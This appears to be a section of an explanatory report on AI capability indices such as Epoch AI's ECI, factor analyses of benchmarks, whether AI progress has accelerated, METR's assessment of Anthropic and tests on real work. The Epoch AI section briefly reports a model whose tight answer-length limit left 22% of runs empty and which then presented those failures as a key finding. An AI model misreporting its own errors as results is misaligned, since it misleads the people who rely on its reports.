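Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard in *AI Cartography* and reached a different view. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and preferred a statistical model with one general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with the size of the AI model, and they treat it as real general capability. The benchmark factors still mattered, since tuning models to follow instructions was associated with higher scores on the factor for instruction following and lower scores on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

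These studies can't establish whether model size distorts the index or causes real differences in capability. If larger models really are more capable, adjusting for size removes some of the capability the index is meant to measure. Adjusting for release date has the same problem, since newer models contain real improvements. An adjusted analysis is useful for comparing models of the same size or age, but it doesn't show that the unadjusted index is wrong.

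### Why researchers count different numbers of dimensions

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports only one factor.

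| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity (Hull method) | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
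| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu, same data | 96 | 12 | Bayesian information criterion | 4 |

The last two rows show how much the answer depends on the rule. The Bayesian information criterion favors adding even a small factor if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A rule that keeps components until they explain 85% of the variance would give a third answer for Zhu's data. It would keep two components, because the first explains 79% and the second 8%.

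The number of models matters too. Random data from a small sample contain some large correlations by chance, so parallel analysis sets a high threshold for keeping a factor. With thousands of models, the threshold drops to just above 1, and smaller factors can pass. This may be one reason Kearns kept five. Very small samples also make almost any solution unstable. Burnell and colleagues' three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

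Researchers can find only the dimensions that their tests and models allow. The language modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found came from four text-prediction tests and could not have appeared without such tests. Near-copies of a model also affect the result. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. A sample that spans many years will also tend to have a stronger general factor than one from a single season, for the reason given in the coding and vision example.

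None of these counts is the true number of AI abilities. The factors' names are also uncertain, because the same correlations fit many rotations of the factors, and each rotation suggests different names. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names from the tests with the highest loadings on each factor. The factor named long-document comprehension includes TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

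### Giving the ECI more dimensions

The ECI formula has room for only one capability, C. A multidimensional version adds further abilities, each with its own weight for each benchmark. With one extra ability A and weight k, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C + kA − D))).

Suppose a benchmark of computer use has a slope α of 0.1, a difficulty D of 150 and a weight k of 1. Two models both have a general capability of 150, but one has an A of +10 and the other −10. The ordinary ECI formula predicts 50% for both. The extended formula predicts 73% for the first and 27% for the second.

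An index that includes people as well as models must also have more than one dimension. If most people beat a model at visual puzzles but the model beats them at graduate-level science, no single scale can rank them correctly on both.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested a formula of this kind on the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted it on some of the models, then used a few answers from each of the others to predict how that model would do on 112 other tasks. With answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average and were more accurate than those of a one-dimensional formula. The best version still included a general ability that affects every question. This supports Zhu's finding that extra dimensions improve prediction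 even when a general factor dominates, although the main analysis by Krumdick and colleagues left out models built for long reasoning.

But extra dimensions need more data. Krumdick and colleagues had every model's answer to every question, whereas the ECI's data lacks most of the possible scores. With a handful of scores per model, many combinations of abilities and weights fit about equally well. The builder then has to add assumptions, for example that each new model in a series is usually better than the last, and the resulting profiles depend partly on those assumptions.

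### Running both tests

Zhu proposes that anyone who introduces a benchmark should publish a structural test and a predictive test beside the scores. With some additions from the problems above, the procedure is:

1. Collect scores on the new benchmark and the existing ones for the same models, with their release dates. Keep one configuration per model, or check that the results hold when you do.
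2. Choose the rule for keeping factors before looking at the results.
3. Predict each benchmark's scores from release date, and subtract the predictions.
4. Fit factors to what remains, and see whether the new benchmark loads on a factor other than the general one.
5. Go back to the original scores. Predict the new benchmark from the average of the others, and then from several factors. Estimate the factors without the models whose scores you are predicting, or information about those models will leak into the predictions.
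6. Report both results with their intervals, and repeat the prediction with at least one non-linear method.

In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares some structure with other benchmarks beyond the general index, and one that passes neither mostly repeats the trend of progress.

The verdict on a new benchmark that passes both tests needs a further check. If other benchmarks predict its scores almost perfectly, it adds little information, however many factors the prediction uses. If they can't predict its scores, it may measure something new or may be mostly noise. Its builder should then check whether repeated runs give the same scores and whether the scores relate to an outcome outside the benchmarks.

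### Who needs a profile

A buyer can use a single index to shortlist models, but usually needs a profile of each model's skills to choose among them. The shortlisted models tend to be recent and have similar totals, so the general factor no longer separates them well and their particular strengths matter more. Maimon and colleagues give the example of two models with almost identical Chatbot Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, but clearly different skill profiles. The order at the top also depends on the scoring method. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

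A forecaster can describe the broad trend with one number as long as the main abilities keep rising together. Forecasting when AI will be able to do bookkeeping requires tracking the abilities that bookkeeping uses. A profile, which scores each ability separately, also helps forecasters notice if developers shift their spending from one ability to another. In Epoch AI's contingent world, where each ability improves only while somebody pays for it, a general index could keep rising for some time after progress in one area had stopped.

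A regulator concerned with a specific danger needs a separate score for it, even if that score correlates strongly with the general index. Suppose skill in hazardous laboratory work correlates with the index at 0.7 and has a standard deviation of 10 points across models. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation of that skill is still about 7 points, so some models could be well above a danger threshold and others well below it. The index can help the regulator decide which models to test first, as long as a low score doesn't exempt a specialised model from testing.

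## Reading the speed of progress from an index

To claim that AI is improving faster than before, a forecaster has to compare the sizes of two gains, so the scale needs equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps.

Lewis starts with two charts of AI progress. The best models' ECI scores rise along a nearly straight line, which suggests steady progress, while their METR time horizons follow a steepening curve, which suggests an approaching explosion. But the logarithm of a model's time horizon correlates well with its ECI, so the two charts show much the same thing on different scales. Judging how fast AI is improving therefore requires deciding which scale, if either, is the right one.

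### The size of an ECI point

Epoch AI uses an S-shaped logistic curve to convert differences in benchmark scores into differences in capability. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% represents about the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. This equivalence comes from the choice of curve, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring the two improvements.

With a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for 23 units and the second for 7. Lewis points out that Epoch AI's researchers found that such a line fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). Scores near 0% and 100% could in principle show which is right, but they are too noisy.

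Lewis doesn't think this choice changes the overall picture much. The correlation between models' ECI scores and their ranks is about 0.97, so a chart of ranks would look similar. The choice matters more for comparing small gaps, such as those between successive versions of a model.

A more serious problem is that Epoch AI assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, any stretching of the scale that kept the models in order would fit the scores equally well. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI, a steady gain of 10 points a year. On a new scale that doubles with every 10 ECI points, they could score 1, 2 and 4. With the benchmarks' curves reshaped to match, every predicted benchmark result would be the same, but the yearly gain would double from 1 to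 2.

Educational researchers ran into this problem when they linked tests for different school years into a single scale. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school.

### When the tests change along with the models

People write new benchmarks to distinguish the models of their time, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply. The ratio rose to about 2 when he switched off a setting that pulls the estimated slopes towards zero.

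Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, and the slope is 0.10 for old tests and 0.15 for new ones. On a new test, a year's progress raises the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.5. If the method applied the old slope to the new test, it would record a gain of 15 points instead of 10. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope to avoid this error, but the estimates depend on the shared curve shape that Lewis doubts.

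Changing the mix of tests in an index can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose models' scores rise by a steady 8 points a year on knowledge tests and 16 on reasoning tests. If a quarter of the tests measure reasoning in the first year and the rest measure knowledge, the average rises by 8 × 0.75 + 16 × 0.25 = 10 points. If three quarters measure reasoning in the second year, the average gain is 14 points. Progress appears 40% faster in the second year, although neither ability improved faster than before.

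Lewis thinks something like this may have happened in 2024. Developers began to release models trained to reason at length, and benchmark builders published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The ECI began to rise faster at about that time. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive", because the new tests may really distinguish between models more sharply, and Epoch AI's method may have corrected for this properly. Older tests may also have low estimated slopes because so many models in the data score near the ceiling on them.

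Contaminated benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, can also distort the gaps between models without changing their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a capability scale from 64 benchmarks and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant capability. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones, and an audit flagged six of these ten for possible contamination. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of 496 models (rank correlation 0.998), but it lowered one estimate of the annual fall in price from 59% to 32% (from 0.89 to 0.38 in logarithms).

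Under a second treatment of errors in the capability estimates, the fall shrank by 0.40 instead of 0.51. Under the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, it shrank by only 0.17, and the 95% interval included zero. The difference came from the estimated price of an extra unit of capability, which roughly halved under the first two treatments. The result shows that two scales can put models in almost exactly the same order and still lead to very different estimates when the distances between models matter. It doesn't show that contamination has exaggerated AI progress, because the average capability of the models on sale rose by about as much with the flagged benchmarks as without them.

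### Two readings of a time horizon

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, the 426-minute gain between them exceeds all previous progress in AI combined, which had produced 293 minutes. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, the gain was log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

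Lewis finds the first reading hard to believe for an ordinary version update. He admits the example is partly a "cheap shot", since both horizons are very uncertain and the same update added only about 40% as much to the 80% horizon as all earlier progress had. But the linear reading will keep producing such results, because anything that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in its whole previous history.

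The exponential growth may reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks more than how AI improves. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them, which fits research on how long people take to answer test questions. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired at tasks from maintaining METR's code, yet few would say the engineers were ten times as capable. If each equal gain in ability multiplies the length of the tasks one can do by the same factor, the logarithm of task length is the better measure of ability. Someone estimating AI's economic value might still prefer task length itself, because employers pay for work by the hour.

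The change from short to long tasks in METR's suite may also look like an acceleration in progress. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks are brief software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Small differences in reliability matter much more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. Models' scores on the suite began to rise faster at about the time they mastered the brief tasks. Lewis concludes that the ECI and the time horizon may both show an acceleration in 2024 because both moved to tests that are more sensitive to small improvements, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that progress sped up.

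### Replies and alternatives

Readers of Lewis's essay mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about how much it matters. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another replied that a linear rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in the time horizon show the same progress in different units. That removes the apparent conflict between the charts, but a forecaster still has to choose a unit before calling progress steady or explosive.

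A third reader pointed out that even temperature has no obviously correct scale. Engineers deal with this by building models that predict an outcome they need from a quantity they can measure, and continually checking those predictions. An index's scale could be justified in the same way if equal steps on it predicted equal gains in some useful outcome. Lewis also finds hope in the history of the thermometer, but he notes that AI has very few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water.

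Comparing developers can partly test whether a scale is stretched. If ECI points are too easy to gain between 150 and 160, every developer's models should seem to improve faster in that range, whenever they reach it. If the speed-up comes at different scores for different developers, it needs another explanation, such as a change in how one of them trains its models or a mix of tests that suits one of them.

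Lewis regards economic figures as the least bad measures, since a dollar of revenue or a lost job means something in itself. But they can also mislead about speed. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

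For example, if one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from $10 billion to $41.5 billion and then to $210 billion. It grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Such trends also can't last. One of Lewis's readers calculated that if Anthropic's trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

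### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the scales as given and uses four measures to test whether progress on them has sped up.

| Measure | Source of the scores | First forecast uses data up to | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Benchmarks of many kinds | June 2024 | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
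| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI compared eight curves for each measure, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that get steadily steeper. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

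A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI tested how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, predicted the later scores and measured the error, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main comparison used errors over the following six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen beforehand. It also removed parts of the data to see whether a different curve would then predict best.

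Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the study gives good evidence that progress accelerated on these scales and much weaker evidence of the shape of that acceleration. The shape matters for forecasts, because extending two straight lines for three years gives a very different result from extending a hyperbola.

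Lewis's objection weakens the time horizon result less than it may seem to, because Epoch AI used the logarithm. The doubling time became shorter, so progress sped up on both the linear and logarithmic readings. But the study doesn't test whether a join between easy and hard tasks caused the change. The result can also depend on the chosen success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes the 80% time horizon as nearly flat after GPT-4, then rising quickly, then returning to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

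WeirdML is the closest the study has to a control, but its straight line has at least three possible explanations. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis notes that it is a single benchmark with a low slope, so a shift to tests with higher slopes could not bend its trend. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study might have missed a real change. The mathematics index gives Lewis's explanation a little more support. Its only component from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30–40% lower than the later components, and the index seems to bend less than the ECI.

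Epoch AI warns that programming and mathematics dominate the three measures on which progress sped up. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields especially suitable for training. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

### How release dates change a slope

Trends also depend on when companies release their models. Suppose a company's capability rises by one point a month. It releases a model scoring 100 in January 2024, another scoring 112 in January 2025, and then one every month. A chart of its best released model stays flat through 2024, jumps 12 points in January 2025, and then rises one point a month. The company seems to have sped up, although only its release schedule changed.

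Epoch AI dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways. The first series contained only models that set a new record, and the second contained only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third carried the best score forward from day to day, as in the example, and the fourth drew a straight line between one record and the next. In the example, the fourth method recovers the steady rise of one point a month.

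Years with many releases can also dominate the average error. If one year has two releases and the next has twelve, an average over releases gives the second year six times the weight. Epoch AI therefore also calculated errors from daily values, and its main conclusions held under all these methods. But interpolation can't show when a company finished a model it didn't release, and by 2026 the leading companies' best models were often unreleased.

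### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to some of this hidden evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies have given it access to their models.

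The main public evidence is the slope of the AECI. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the assessment, reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on a scale's zero or unit. If Anthropic doubled every AECI score, the slopes would rise from 15 and 29 points a year to 30 and 58, and their ratio would be unchanged. But the ratio shows how much progress has sped up only if every point represents the same amount of improvement. If a point above the October 2025 level represents half as much improvement as a point below it, the later slope is equivalent to 14.5 of the lower points a year, so progress has not sped up.

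The ratio is also sensitive to the earlier slope. If the later slope is 29, the ratio is 2.2 with an earlier slope of 13 and 1.7 with an earlier slope of 17. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR warned that its estimate could be too high because of Anthropic's comparatively slow past progress or models overfitted to benchmarks.

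| What the estimate includes | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main AECI estimate, with internal models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates with other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers as well | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

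The confidence interval describes the uncertainty within one method, while the range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how the result varies with the method, for instance with different assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are. At the low end of that range there is hardly any acceleration. For the last row, METR considered evidence that it could not publish as well as the AECI.

The unreleased models help distinguish a lasting increase in speed from a single jump. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, but Opus 4.7, which was released later, scored only 1.0 above it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate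 of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

The two patterns can produce the same gain in the first year. A jump of 14 points followed by the old slope of 15 points a year gives a gain of 29 after one year, and so does a new slope of 29 points a year. After two years, the gain is 44 points with the jump and 58 with the new slope. METR had only about a year of data after October 2025, so it relied heavily on the latest models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) lists three models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026. The last of them, known only as Model 4, scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1.

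The 172.5 for Mythos 5.1 is well above the 161.98 in the system card Anthropic published with the model, most likely because Anthropic re-estimated the scale with other models or tests in between. A forecaster who took the earlier models' scores from system cards and the latest ones from METR's data would overstate progress by about ten points.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed where its conclusions depended on redacted material.

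*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of that report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. These estimates are all too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference matters if a company's policy has a threshold at 2.

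### What caused the acceleration

A change in an index's slope doesn't reveal its cause. METR considered growth in computing, staff and data, as well as changes in algorithms, and concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed in October 2026, and thought other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about its size. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its causal judgement.

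The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in a November 2026 comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company had one break, so the industry's frontier isn't moving four times as fast as before. The second break might simply reflect Anthropic's adoption of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI.

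METR's finding about computing doesn't rule out reasoning training as the cause, since a company can change how it trains its models without buying computing power any faster. Future data should show a roughly constant new slope if reasoning training caused a single change, and a rising one if AI is doing more and more of the research and nothing else holds progress back. The sparse data so far look roughly linear on both sides of the break, according to nostalgebraist, but a year is a short time to see a slope increase twice.

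A steady trend on another company's internal index over the same months would not contradict METR's assessment. The two companies may use AI differently in their research or adopt new training methods at different times. Their indices may also contain different tests, and a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another. Checking whether the companies' progress really differed would require scoring both companies' models on the same tests and knowing when each model was finished.

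### From a slope to a date

Forecasters use these estimates to predict when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions three times in 2026, and each change depended on the choice of measure.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts for an "automated coder" about a year and a half earlier. It defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was METR's revised task suite, which showed faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to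 one.

The table shows how much such changes matter, using a simplified calculation of the months until a model reaches the required horizon. The calculation assumes that the best model has an 80% time horizon of one hour, that a working year has 2,000 hours, and that the doubling time stays constant.

| Required 80% time horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
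| Three working years | 69 | 50 |
| One working year | 60 | 44 |

The group's actual model is more complicated because the doubling time can change as AI speeds up research. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that this way of forecasting had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should get steeper. The group therefore added revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers as starting points for its forecasts.

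METR's assessment then changed the forecast again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

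One estimate puts the speed-up from AI at about 1.7, by combining METR's overall estimate of a doubling in speed with its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. One way to get this figure is to attribute 80% of the increase to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were really 1.3 times or three times as fast as before, and the same calculation would then give 1.2 or 2.4.

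Cotra then estimates how much faster AI must be making individual researchers, assuming that progress comes from computing power and better methods, and that AI speeds up only the methods. If both normally contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. In Cotra's simple model, finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or ninefold. With other assumptions about the methods, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, and settles on about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

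The same arithmetic with a ratio of 1.4, the estimate that includes other developers' models, implies that methods improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers work 3.2 times as fast. Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally. But EconoTimes describes 12 as the high end of the estimates in internal polls, and METR gave them little weight because the staff had answered without much thought. The agreement therefore only weakly supports a doubling of overall progress.

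## Checking an index against real work

A faster rise in an index matters to most people only if models with higher scores also do more useful work. The direct way to check this is criterion validation, which compares the index with an outcome that wasn't used to build it. Agreement between two indices isn't enough, because both may leave out the same part of the work.

### Predicting before measuring

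Suppose a software company wants to know whether a capability index predicts which models it can trust to repair its code. It measures this by the share of a model's repairs that its engineers accept. Before testing any new models, it writes down a prediction, based on last year's models, that engineers will accept 35% of the repairs from a model that scores 140, and 15 percentage points more for every further 10 points on the index. It also decides to stop using the index if the predictions miss by more than 10 percentage points on average. Three new models then attempt the same 100 repairs, and the engineers judge the results without knowing which model wrote each one.

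| Model | Index | Predicted acceptance | Actual acceptance | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| B | 150 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| C | 160 | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

The average miss is 8.3 points, so the index passes. But if engineers accepted 45% of all repairs last year, the company could have predicted 45% for every new model without an index and missed by only 10 points on average. The index also ranks C above B, although B's repairs were better. The average miss doesn't show this error, which a company needs to know about when deciding whether to pay more for C.

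The company has to make its prediction in advance because anyone who sees the results first can pick the outcome, curve or set of models that makes the index look best. Cotra (2026) made such a prediction and reported the miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In early March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too low. However, the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the forecast's range, so the estimate can hardly prove the forecast wrong.

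### Why most checks use other benchmarks

Cotra was predicting a benchmark result, and most published checks of AI indices also compare benchmarks with other benchmarks or with users' votes. These scores already exist for the same models and cost almost nothing to download. Testing models on real work requires collecting tasks and paying experts to grade the results. If each result takes an hour to grade, grading six models on eleven tasks takes 66 hours, and a second grader doubles that. Companies with good records of real work often keep them secret. By the time the outcomes are known, newer models may have replaced the ones tested.

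Benchmarks tend to resemble one another. METR designed the tasks in its older suite to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Many other benchmarks have the same features, so scores on two of them can agree closely even if neither tests whether a model can find out what a client wants.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in October. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders used a rubric listing what Epoch AI would require of an employee's work. A model's score is the percentage of rubric items it meets, and Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that scored 100%.

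According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that round covered six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% and had nearly equal ECI scores, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

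In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. When graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

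According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the two models roughly tie on the ECI, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174. Anyone who used the index to choose between them for Epoch AI's work would have expected little difference, but the gap was 17 points. The index correctly ranked these as the two strongest models in general, but it did not show which was better for this employer.

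Two models with opposite strengths can tie on a general index. In September, Lee calculated separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. A similar difference between their successors could explain part of the 17 points, since Epoch AI's staff spend more time on writing and analysis than on competition mathematics.

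Chance could explain part of it too. Suppose a test has 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between two models averages 17 points, with a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error is 25/√11, or 7.5 points, and the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 0 to 34 points. A single task on which one model scores 100% and the other 0% moves the average by 9 points. Six models are also too few to show how well the ECI predicts performance on work in general. If index and work scores correlated at 0.7 across six models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.96.

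Equal increases in the rubric percentage also don't represent equal progress. Hong and colleagues warn that a model with 65% may have met mostly the easier items, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Adding one fully solved task to eleven that average 65% would raise the average to 68%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay below 100% indefinitely while AI takes over more of the work.

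### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks, which bring METR's tests closer to real research. Models kept improving quickly on tasks with clear success criteria, with their time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with eightfold if it doubled every four months.

Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. For one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that they didn't consider any of them useful. For another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers can't easily train models on work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

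The weakness was already present in METR's original study, where no model passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. That result doesn't mean models have stopped improving at messy work. A test on which every model gets zero can't measure progress any more than a saturated test can, so METR's evaluation-design task will be of little use to forecasters until some designs are good enough to use.

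Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The old suite was already short of very long tasks with reliable human times, and fast progress makes the shortage worse. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours needs 300-hour tasks a year later. Each would take one person seven and a half weeks of full-time work, and METR would need several people to get a reliable time. Open-ended tasks avoid some of the saturation but need human graders, who may disagree.

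### Trials with software developers

The best way to find out whether AI makes people faster is a randomised trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

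Software benchmark scores had been rising steeply, and the trial was an early warning against reading them as productivity gains. It also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping or hindering them. But it covered only one kind of developer using the tools of early 2025, so it no longer describes what AI does for programmers.

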